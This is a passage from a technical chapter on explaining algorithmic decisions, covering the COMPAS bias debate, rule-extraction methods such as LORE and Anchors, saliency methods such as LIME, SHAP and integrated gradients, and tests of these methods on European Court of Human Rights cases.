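For its 2016 analysis of racial bias in COMPAS, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes fitting a logistic regression (a formula that turns weighted facts into a probability) to 6,172 of these people, including 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. The regression, in effect a global surrogate for COMPAS, predicted whether COMPAS gave a medium or high score rather than a low one. Its inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years.

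The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. From this, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. But the 45% applies to only one type of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical Black man, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men are instead under 25 with five prior offences, the chances are about 76% and 83%, a relative difference of 10%.

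ProPublica also compared the scores of 7,214 people with whether they reoffended over the next two years, a test that needed no surrogate. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score.

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias by appealing to a different definition of fairness, predictive parity, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. COMPAS came close to this by ProPublica's own count, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Both sets of figures can be right because about 51% of the Black defendants in the sample reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. When the rates differ this much, a score that is equally reliable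 for both groups will generally produce unequal error rates. Rudin, Wang and Coker point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) that the company gave no argument for why the justice system benefits from a secret model.

Rudin and colleagues also reject drawing conclusions about COMPAS itself from ProPublica's regression. They repeated the regression on 5,759 people and found an even larger race coefficient, 0.521. They think this proves little because a rule based on race can imitate a model that never uses race, a point Rudin also makes more generally. According to ProPublica, race is not one of COMPAS's 137 questions, so the issue is whether the answers to those questions stand in for it.

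They then tried to reconstruct how COMPAS handles age. They interpreted its documentation to mean that each additional year lowers the raw score (the number behind the 1–10 scale) by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people without a record, should form a straight line. Instead, the decline slows with age, from about 0.056 a year up to age 33 to 0.032 a year between 33 and 50 and 0.021 a year after that.

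The researchers subtracted this age effect and used four kinds of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. The most accurate kind had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues seem to get one detail wrong when they fault ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age, since the published regression uses three age bands. A similar objection still applies, because the bands are wide. On Rudin and colleagues' own curve, a 26-year-old's raw score is about 0.74 higher than a 44-year-old's, but ProPublica puts both in the same band. Since Black defendants were younger (a median age of 27 against 33), the race coefficient may have absorbed part of the effect of age.

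Their own conclusion is tentative too. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use, and after subtracting the effect of age, they could explain surprisingly little of what remained of the scores. Adding race also reduced the error slightly in all eight of their comparisons, across the general and violence scores. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check their reconstruction.

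ProPublica established a large gap in error rates, and neither reply eliminates it. Rudin and colleagues can partly explain the gap, because a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or under also has a false alarm rate about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants. ProPublica's regression did not establish that COMPAS adds points for race or for a substitute for race. Rudin and colleagues showed that the scores are compatible with a formula that has little or no such effect, but they did not show that COMPAS uses one.

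Inferring how a model works from an extracted rule is safer when researchers know the model's inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models on records of people released from prison in North Carolina, and the records included race. One anchor for a prediction of re-arrest was that the person was male, Black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had committed a crime not against property. The researchers concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. By contrast, outsiders have built imitations of COMPAS that are about equally accurate with and without race. When several rules fit about equally well, whoever picks the explanation can pick one that makes the model look good.

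### Fidelity and stability in tests

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on ProPublica's data, using black boxes they had trained to predict the COMPAS risk category. LORE's rules therefore came from a tree that approximated a model that approximated COMPAS. One rule assigns high risk to African-American recidivists aged 39 or under. Race is not an input to COMPAS, and "recidivist" appears to record whether the person reoffended after the assessment, which could not have been an input either.

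On this data the local trees had an average fidelity of 0.992, compared with 0.935 for a single global tree. They were also simpler, with about five levels instead of twelve. Guidotti and colleagues calculated fidelity as an F1 score rather than as the share of matches. They measured it on the same invented neighbours they had used to fit the trees, which makes a high score easier to reach. For the person whose decision was being explained, the tree agreed with the model 94% of the time, and in the other 6% of cases LORE explained a decision the model had not made.

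The counter-rules were much less reliable. Across the COMPAS data, a German credit dataset and a dataset on incomes, the model gave the predicted new decision only 59% of the time when the researchers changed a person's data to fit a counter-rule. A refused borrower who followed such a rule would have about a four in ten chance of being refused again. The four simpler ways of generating neighbours that Guidotti and colleagues tried did even worse.

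Anchors are as precise as promised but apply to very few people. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on the North Carolina records, average precision was between 93.4% and 95.8%. Average coverage was 6.8% for a logistic regression, 4.8% for a set of boosted trees and 1.1%, or about one person in ninety, for a neural network. Coverage is lowest for borderline decisions, which are often the ones people most want to contest. In the income data, one prediction that the model made with a probability of 0.57 needed an anchor with nine conditions.

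Both methods use random sampling, so a second run can produce a different rule for the same person. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times per case and measured the overlap between the facts used in different runs, where 1 means identical sets. On the COMPAS data, LORE scored 0.83 and 0.71 with two of the black boxes, and Anchors scored 0.79 and 0.70. On the German credit data, with one of the same black boxes, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors scored 0.32. With Anchors, a borrower who asked for the reason twice might get two rules with about a third of their facts in common.

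*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) also rates Anchors and surrogate decision trees poorly, giving both the lowest possible mark for stability, 1 out of 5. These marks are expert judgements based on earlier literature, not new measurements.

Rules for different people can also contradict each other. If one defendant's anchor is "detain if more than three prior offences" and another's is "release if over 45", a 50-year-old with five prior offences satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely in practice. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) tested Anchors and found that it does not prevent them. A public authority that has to treat like cases alike would find it awkward to publish two such rules, even if each was accurate for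 the person who received it.

These methods work less well on text than on tables. *Anchors* reports short rules such as "if the words 'not' and 'bad' appear, the review is positive", but a court judgment runs to thousands of words. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reran Anchors on the same texts and found an agreement of 0.160 between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

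*J-Miner* (2026) builds compact rules from variables inside language models that classify text. In one test, these rules had a fidelity of 80.5% for sentiment and 84.7% for toxicity, compared with 62.3% and 61.0% for rules based on surface features of the text. However, a legal reader would have to find out what each internal variable stands for before they could understand the rules.

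## How saliency methods score the inputs

A saliency method scores every part of the input for its importance to the output. This includes facts that a short rule can leave out, such as the defendant's age in "detain if P and F". The parts can be the facts in a table or the words of a judgment, and software shows their scores as a bar chart or as highlighted text. The methods measure different things, and most compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that somebody has to choose.

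The differences are easy to see in the invented detention model because its formula is known. The defendant again has a pending charge ($P$) and an earlier failure to appear ($F$), is under 25 ($Y$), and scores 0.80.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

$$o_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the full input and $f(x_{-i})$ the output without part $i$. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, use a version for text called leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. (Comprehensiveness, described earlier, does the same with a whole passage.)

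In the detention model, removing a fact means setting it to 0. Without the pending charge, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so $P$ gets 0.50. $F$ gets 0.40 and $Y$ gets 0.10. Each number correctly measures how much the score would fall if that fact alone were absent.

These numbers add up to 1.00, but this defendant scores only 0.70 more than one with none of the three facts, so the numbers are not shares of the score. The model adds 0.30 for the combination of $P$ and $F$, and removing either fact removes the full 0.30, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion can also understate a fact's effect when a judgment mentions the fact twice. As with comprehensiveness, such a fact can score close to zero.

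### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several parts at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it two years before Anchors. For a text it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
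4. Fit a linear formula $g$, which adds up a separate effect for each word and uses only a limited number of words. The coefficients are the scores.

The fit minimises the weighted error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $D$ its distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A word's score is therefore its average effect on the output across texts similar to this one. It need not be the effect of deleting the word from the actual text.

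Suppose LIME uses all eight combinations of facts in the detention model and halves a combination's weight for each fact removed. The scores are then 0.40 for $P$, 0.30 for $F$ and 0.10 for $Y$. With equal weights they are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, and with a very narrow neighbourhood they approach the occlusion scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The score for the pending charge therefore varies between 0.35 and 0.50 depending on $\sigma$, a setting that readers of the explanation will rarely see.

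The fitted formula is a local surrogate and can be inaccurate even for the case it explains. With halved weights, it gives this defendant about 0.77 instead of 0.80, because it adds up separate effects and cannot reproduce the effect of a combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular around a case for any linear formula to describe it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

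LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. A word count, which doesn't depend on LIME, confirmed the problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

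As with LORE and Anchors, running LIME again can give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the uncertainty is too large to overlook. Sovrano and colleagues rate the stability of both LIME and Anchors at 1 out of 5, and that of SHAP at 4.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on them. The calculation starts from the baseline and adds the defendant's facts one at a time. It records how much each fact raises the output at the moment it comes in, and averages this over every possible order:

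$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ facts, and $S$ is the group of facts already added. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the facts in $S$ have the defendant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before fact $i$.

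With a baseline defendant who has none of the three facts and scores 0.10, the six orders give:

| Order | P adds | F adds | Y adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, F, Y | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| P, Y, F | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Y, P, F | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| F, P, Y | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F, Y, P | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Y, F, P | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.25** | **0.10** |

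The 0.30 for the combination is credited to whichever of $P$ and $F$ comes second, so on average each gets half. The scores now add up to 0.70, the whole difference from the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- **Local accuracy.** The scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness.** A fact that is absent from the input gets zero.
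- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The theorem requires us to specify beforehand what the model outputs when a fact is absent. It determines how to divide the 0.70 among the facts, but it doesn't justify comparing this defendant with one to whom none of them apply.

### The choice of baseline

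Suppose we compare the defendant with someone who also has a pending charge but neither of the other facts. $P$ is the same for both, so its score is 0. We always add $F$ when a charge is already pending, so its score is 0.40.

| Baseline | Baseline score | P | F | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three facts | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Pending charge only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
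| Average of all eight defendants | 0.375 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Changing the baseline changes the main "reason" for the high score from the pending charge to the failure to appear, although the model and the defendant are the same. Both sets of scores are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline. An authority that preferred not to draw attention to an unproven charge could choose the second baseline and still report only accurate scores.

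Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction as the starting point, as in the last row. That average depends on who is in the data, so it is less neutral than it sounds. In a county where nearly everyone assessed has a pending charge, for example, that charge would get a low score.

Age never changes the advice, but it has a positive SHAP score in all three rows because these rows explain the model's score of 0.80. If we apply the same method to the advice, using the first baseline and coding detention as 1 and release as 0, $P$ and $F$ get 0.50 each and $Y$ gets 0. A bar chart of SHAP scores therefore means little to a judge who doesn't know whether it explains the model's score or its advice.

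A questionnaire with 137 yes/no items would have about $10^{41}$ combinations of present and absent facts, so software has to sample them. It also has to fill in the absent facts from data. It can draw them independently of the known facts, which can produce impossible people, such as an 18-year-old with twenty years of convictions, or it can fill in what is typical of people who share the known facts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the facts are statistically independent, which facts about defendants rarely are.

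The second way avoids creating impossible people but, like an extracted rule, can give credit to a fact the model never uses. If the residents of one district were exactly the people with pending charges, the district would get half the credit that belongs to the charge. A SHAP score for race in COMPAS could be positive even if the formula never used race. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but their approximations often use the first as a shortcut.

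### Integrated gradients

Saliency methods for neural networks can also use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. The gradient alone can miss an important input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 only because of the input.

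Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, along the line between them. Each input's score is the part of the total change in output that comes from changes in that input along this line. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the actual input. The calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, so it is practical for long texts.

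For the detention model and the first two baselines, integrated gradients give the same scores as Shapley values. To compute them, the method has to run the formula on inputs that can't occur, such as a defendant with half a pending charge. For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's numerical representation with a row of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Suppose a housing benefit pays the smaller of the claimant's rent and a local limit, and the rent is 100 and the limit 300. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attribute the entire payment to the rent, because the rent is the smaller amount all the way from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values attribute 50 each to the rent and the limit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function with small numbers, call the preference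 for either answer somewhat subjective. For this claimant, the integrated gradients answer seems more useful, because a higher limit would not change the payment.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) corrected the theory in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which gives four sets of conditions that each single out the method. How to choose the baseline remains an open question.

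### Attention weights

Attention weights need no separate calculation, because the network computes them anyway while it makes its prediction. In a simple text classifier, the network gives each token $t$ a number $s_t$, turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, and mixes its internal representations $h_t$ of the tokens in those proportions:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

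The prediction comes from the mixture $h$. A weight of 0.30 on the word "waited" means this word's representation makes up 30% of the mixture. But the representation already contains information from the surrounding words, so the weight may instead reflect "nine years". A weight is also never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the outcome.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested attention on recurrent networks, which process text word by word. They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, attention's correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. For sorting messages into hockey and baseball, both correlations were about 0.1. With a much simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, the correlation with gradients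 was usually above 0.6. Jain and Wallace admit that gradients don't give the true explanation either, but the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

In a second test, they changed only the attention weights in the network. In one negative review, the model had given a high weight to "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same prediction. They concluded that a heatmap of attention weights does not show why the model made its prediction.

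Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the second argument. The network learns its weights together with its other parts, so a researcher who inserts weights by hand for one review hasn't shown that a trained model would ever produce them. They also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, so shuffling the weights on those tasks changes little. For sorting news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights on all words and 0.964 with learned weights.

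Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the attention weights carry information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. In identifying diabetes patients from hospital notes, this network had an F1 score of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original network's weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions using different attention weights. In a task on types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones.

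Together, these results support the moderate conclusion of *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a reliable indicator of it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers, including LEGAL-BERT and current language models, have many.

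Newer evidence from a language model supports the same conclusion. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a model is told not to use a certain word. Where the word was hardest to avoid, average attention to it was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model followed the instruction. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The attention weights showed where information could flow, but not how the model used it.

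### Sanity checks and disagreement

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check as a minimum requirement for saliency methods. The check replaces the values a network has learned with random numbers and runs the saliency method again. If the highlighted parts stay the same, they cannot reflect anything the network learned. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list failed sanity checks among the common problems. Passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since scores can change with the model and still be wrong.

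Comparing methods with each other is another check that doesn't require the true account. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods. One of their models, a neural network, predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, which has twenty facts per applicant.

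On short news texts, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top eleven positions. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. Court judgments are much longer than these news texts, so there is little reason to expect the methods to agree more on them.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their work. One recalled a loan refusal where one method scored the applicant's bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another as a reason against it. In 86% of responses in a separate study, people either picked a method by an arbitrary rule, such as a personal favourite, or did not know how to choose. Developers can also deliberately build models that make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations.

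Some disagreement between methods is harmless. In the detention model, occlusion gives the pending charge 0.50 and Shapley values give it 0.35, and both numbers are right because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices about what absence means, which baseline to use, which path to follow from that baseline, which inputs count as similar, and how to pass scores back through a network. In their words, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, which would at least let an opposing party ask for the scores under another baseline.

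Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree on them. This may make a model easier to work with, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), a study by lawyers and engineers, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues regard agreement as a possible sign of correctness and find no established way to proceed when explanations conflict.

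### What a score cannot tell about a change

A refused borrower who sees a positive score for income will probably infer that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

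- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each fact, a fact's score depends only on its own effect.

Suppose the baseline is an income of zero and the applicant earns 30,000. Model A gives an approval probability of 0.20 at zero and 0.60 at 30,000, where the probability is still rising. Model B gives the same two probabilities, but its probability peaks at 25,000 and is falling by 30,000. If income is the only fact that affects the probability, completeness requires its score to be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in both models, even though earning slightly more would help the applicant under Model A and hurt under Model B.

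The general proof works in the same way. It fixes how the model behaves near the applicant, then changes the model elsewhere, where the baseline lies, to give the score any chosen value. Every score is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to models with many facts, because the proof can use models in which only one fact has an effect.

The theorem expresses this as a limit on any test that uses only the scores to choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising" and "falling":

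$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The two terms are the lowest probabilities of a correct answer when the first hypothesis is true and when the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no test based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum than a coin toss.

The proof needs two assumptions. The fact must be able to take many values around its actual one, with part of the baseline outside that range, and the type of model must be flexible enough to take the shapes the proof requires. Neural networks usually are, but linear formulas aren't. The theorem also doesn't cover the detention model, because its facts can only be yes or no.

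The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used the scores to infer whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all these tests. The choice of baseline affected the results, but nothing indicated in advance which baseline would work better. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

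The theorem concerns what users cannot infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later papers misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a small change in the inputs matters, without false alarms. This calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. A lender can easily run its own model 20,000 times, but a borrower would need access to it.

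### Correlated facts and retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' own proof concerns global rankings, which order the facts by their average importance over all cases. When some facts are correlated and equally useful, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and put all the facts in order. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are two such facts in predicting default. Two equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, even if the models differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A single ranking for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the order of the two facts undecided.

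The proof is a few lines long, and a computer has checked it. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports a related result for single cases, where Shapley scores can behave inconsistently when one fact duplicates another.

To reduce reversals, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores and reporting a tie where the facts are interchangeable. In their tests, this brought reversals below 1%. A regulator could use such an average to learn which facts this type of model tends to rely on. It is less useful to a refused borrower, because the refusal came from one model, which may have relied on income far more than the average suggests.

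## Saliency methods tested on court cases

Researchers usually test a saliency method on court cases by comparing the passages it highlights with the ones a lawyer would pick. The two often differ, either because the explanation is inaccurate or because the model really does rely on things no lawyer would accept as reasons. Determining which is true requires further evidence about the model, which is scarce. Resck and colleagues note that the papers in their survey generally don't use their explanations to identify the systems' shortcomings.

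### Early comparisons with legal experts

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that must select its own rationale. The network takes the facts of a European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) case and predicts which rights the applicant claimed the state had violated, which is easier than predicting the ruling. It scores each paragraph between 0 and 1 and drops those that score 0.5 or less. The remaining paragraphs are the rationale, and the network bases its prediction on them alone. A penalty during training keeps the rationale to about 30% of the paragraphs.

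A lawyer with experience of the Court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. For each case, the researchers took the same number of the network's top-ranked paragraphs and counted how many the lawyer had also marked. The best version of the network averaged a 53.6% match, compared with 35.1% for random selection.

The mismatch probably comes from the network rather than the explanation, because the dropped paragraphs don't reach the final step. An earlier layer mixes information between paragraphs, though, so a little of a dropped paragraph may still get through. The highlighted paragraphs also show that the network mistakenly treated references to health problems and medical examinations as support for claims of torture or ill-treatment, and appeals to higher courts as support for claims of unlawful detention, even without concrete evidence.

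The network also did not need many of the paragraphs it selected. Its F1 score was 72.8% on the whole text, 70.5% on the selected paragraphs alone and still 55.9% on the remaining ones, while a random classifier scored 30.8%. When different paragraphs tell the same story, a model and a lawyer can make different selections that are both reasonable. The lawyer agreed that some of the marked paragraphs were often enough to justify the claim.

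Malik and colleagues published about 35,000 Indian Supreme Court cases in 2021, according to the survey *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023). Legal experts explained some of the outcomes and ranked their explanations by importance. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) reports that Malik and colleagues masked parts of the text and found that the occlusion scores did not match the experts' judgements about which parts mattered. It also reports that in 2022 Santosh and colleagues tried to stop ECtHR models from using distracting cues, so that their predictions would follow expert reasoning more closely.

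A year later, Xu and colleagues found low agreement on ECtHR rationales, both between experts and models and among the experts. A method that fails to match one lawyer might therefore have matched another. To interpret a method's agreement with a lawyer, readers also need to know how well two lawyers agree on the same cases, which few studies report.

### Correlations with the passages the Court cited

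Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the Court's own references instead of relying on a single expert. A ruling often cites numbered paragraphs of the facts, and they had such references for 2,770 cases. They trained LEGAL-BERT to predict, for each article of the Convention, whether the applicant had not claimed a violation, had claimed one and won, or had claimed one and lost.

The model predicted the first two outcomes well, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.78, but scored only 0.17 on the third, correctly identifying 87 of the 842 claims that the Court rejected. That result alone is a reason to doubt that the model had learned why the Court rejects claims.

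They then scored every paragraph with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations, which measure how much a paragraph matters for choosing one outcome over another. The table shows the rank correlation between these scores and the Court's references, with random scores as a baseline.

| Actual outcome | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanations | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
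| Not claimed | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Claimed and violated | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
| Claimed but not violated | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

The correlations range from 0.003 to 0.094, ignoring the sign. Even a perfect match would score below 1, because a paragraph is either cited or not. If the Court cited 30% of the paragraphs, the maximum would be about 0.8, far above any value in the table. The highest figure, 0.094, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.088 is, but the same method gave −0.060 for the same outcome when the researchers repeated the test with Longformer, a network that accepts longer texts.

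The Court's references are an imperfect target. Chalkidis and colleagues had their lawyer check such references and found that they omit relevant facts and include some facts for technical reasons. The references still carry some information. On the 50 cases marked both ways, the network that chose its own paragraphs matched 45.1% of the Court's references, compared with 30.2% for random selection.

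In one custody dispute, a father claimed violations of his rights to a fair trial and to family life, and won only on family life. The model correctly predicted that the fair-trial claim would fail. Contrastive explanations ranked first a paragraph describing how a court dismissed the father's request because he hadn't submitted the required documents. The Court had also cited this paragraph, which gives a sensible reason for rejecting the claim. The second-ranked paragraph described the mother refusing to cooperate with supervised meetings. Integrated gradients ranked first a paragraph about an order granting the father four hours a week with his daughter. Staliūnaitė and colleagues read these last two paragraphs as supporting the father's claim. All three paragraphs are about the dispute, but a reader couldn't work out the predicted outcome from them.

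### Erasing legal concepts

The same researchers also ran a test that needs no highlighting. Concept erasure removes the trace of a legal concept from a model's internal representation of a case and checks whether the predictions get worse:

1. Experts label cases by whether a concept is present, such as whether the proceedings took a reasonable time. The labels covered 20 factors in 735 fair-trial cases, and seven types of legal argument in 373 decisions on other rights.
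2. A linear classifier learns to detect the concept from the numbers in the model's last layer.
3. The method changes those numbers so that no linear classifier can detect the concept any more.
4. The model predicts the outcome from the changed numbers. If it had been relying on the concept, its F1 score should fall.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that F1 fell by at most 0.26 after erasure and call this insignificant. That would be a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, but the figure probably comes from comparing scores across two different sets of cases. It matches a fall from 0.39 to 0.13 on rejected claims. The 0.13 comes from the legal-argument cases, while the 0.39 appears to come from the fair-trial cases, where the score stays close to 0.39 after erasure. Within the fair-trial cases, the largest loss was 0.16, on violations, after erasing information about whether the defence could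 fairly examine witnesses.

The clearest result concerns reasonable time, the issue in the earlier example of the nine-year wait. The classifier detected this concept with an F1 score of 0.63 before erasure and 0 afterwards. The model's F1 score went from 0.35 to 0.36 on violations and from 0.39 to 0.37 on rejected claims. So the model apparently performed about as well without the concept that a lawyer would start from.

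Most of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. For 11 of the 20 fair-trial factors, the classifier had an F1 score of 0 on the test cases even before erasure, so there was nothing to erase. The rounded accuracies suggest there were only about 32 of these cases. The model's F1 score on violations in them was only 0.35 before erasure, so it had little performance to lose. Earlier layers may also use a concept without leaving a separate trace of it in the last layer. For most of the concepts, the test couldn't have detected the model using them, even though the results are consistent with a model that ignores legal concepts.

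### A corrected dataset and two ways of selecting passages

Errors in the labels can also make an accurate explanation look wrong. The "non-violations" in the 2019 ECtHR dataset include the inadmissible applications mentioned earlier, as well as cases in which the Court had found a violation but its conclusion lacked the expected keywords. A model trained on these labels may learn to spot signs of inadmissibility. An accurate explanation would highlight those signs, but a lawyer looking for reasons why the state had respected the Convention would reject it.

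Namazov and colleagues criticise the 2021 dataset from Chalkidis and colleagues on the same grounds, but by their own count it is much cleaner, with 726 real non-violations out of 762 in training. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used an extended version of the 2021 data, so wrong labels probably don't explain their results. The bigger problem with the 2021 data is how few real non-violations it has, about 1,000 in all, compared with 1,573 in the new dataset.

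Namazov and colleagues used two methods to explain their classifier's predictions on 334 test cases. The first, MaRC, gives every token a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights until the kept text preserves the prediction, the removed text doesn't, and the kept tokens are few and next to each other. The second, ISR, scores the tokens with seven methods, including LIME, integrated gradients, attention and random numbers. For each case, it picks the scoring method and passage length for which masking changes the prediction most.

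The table gives the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, rescaled against a blank text. The last two columns show how well the classifier did on the selected passages alone and on the text without them. The classifier's F1 score on the full text was 0.77.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, passages only | F1, passages removed |
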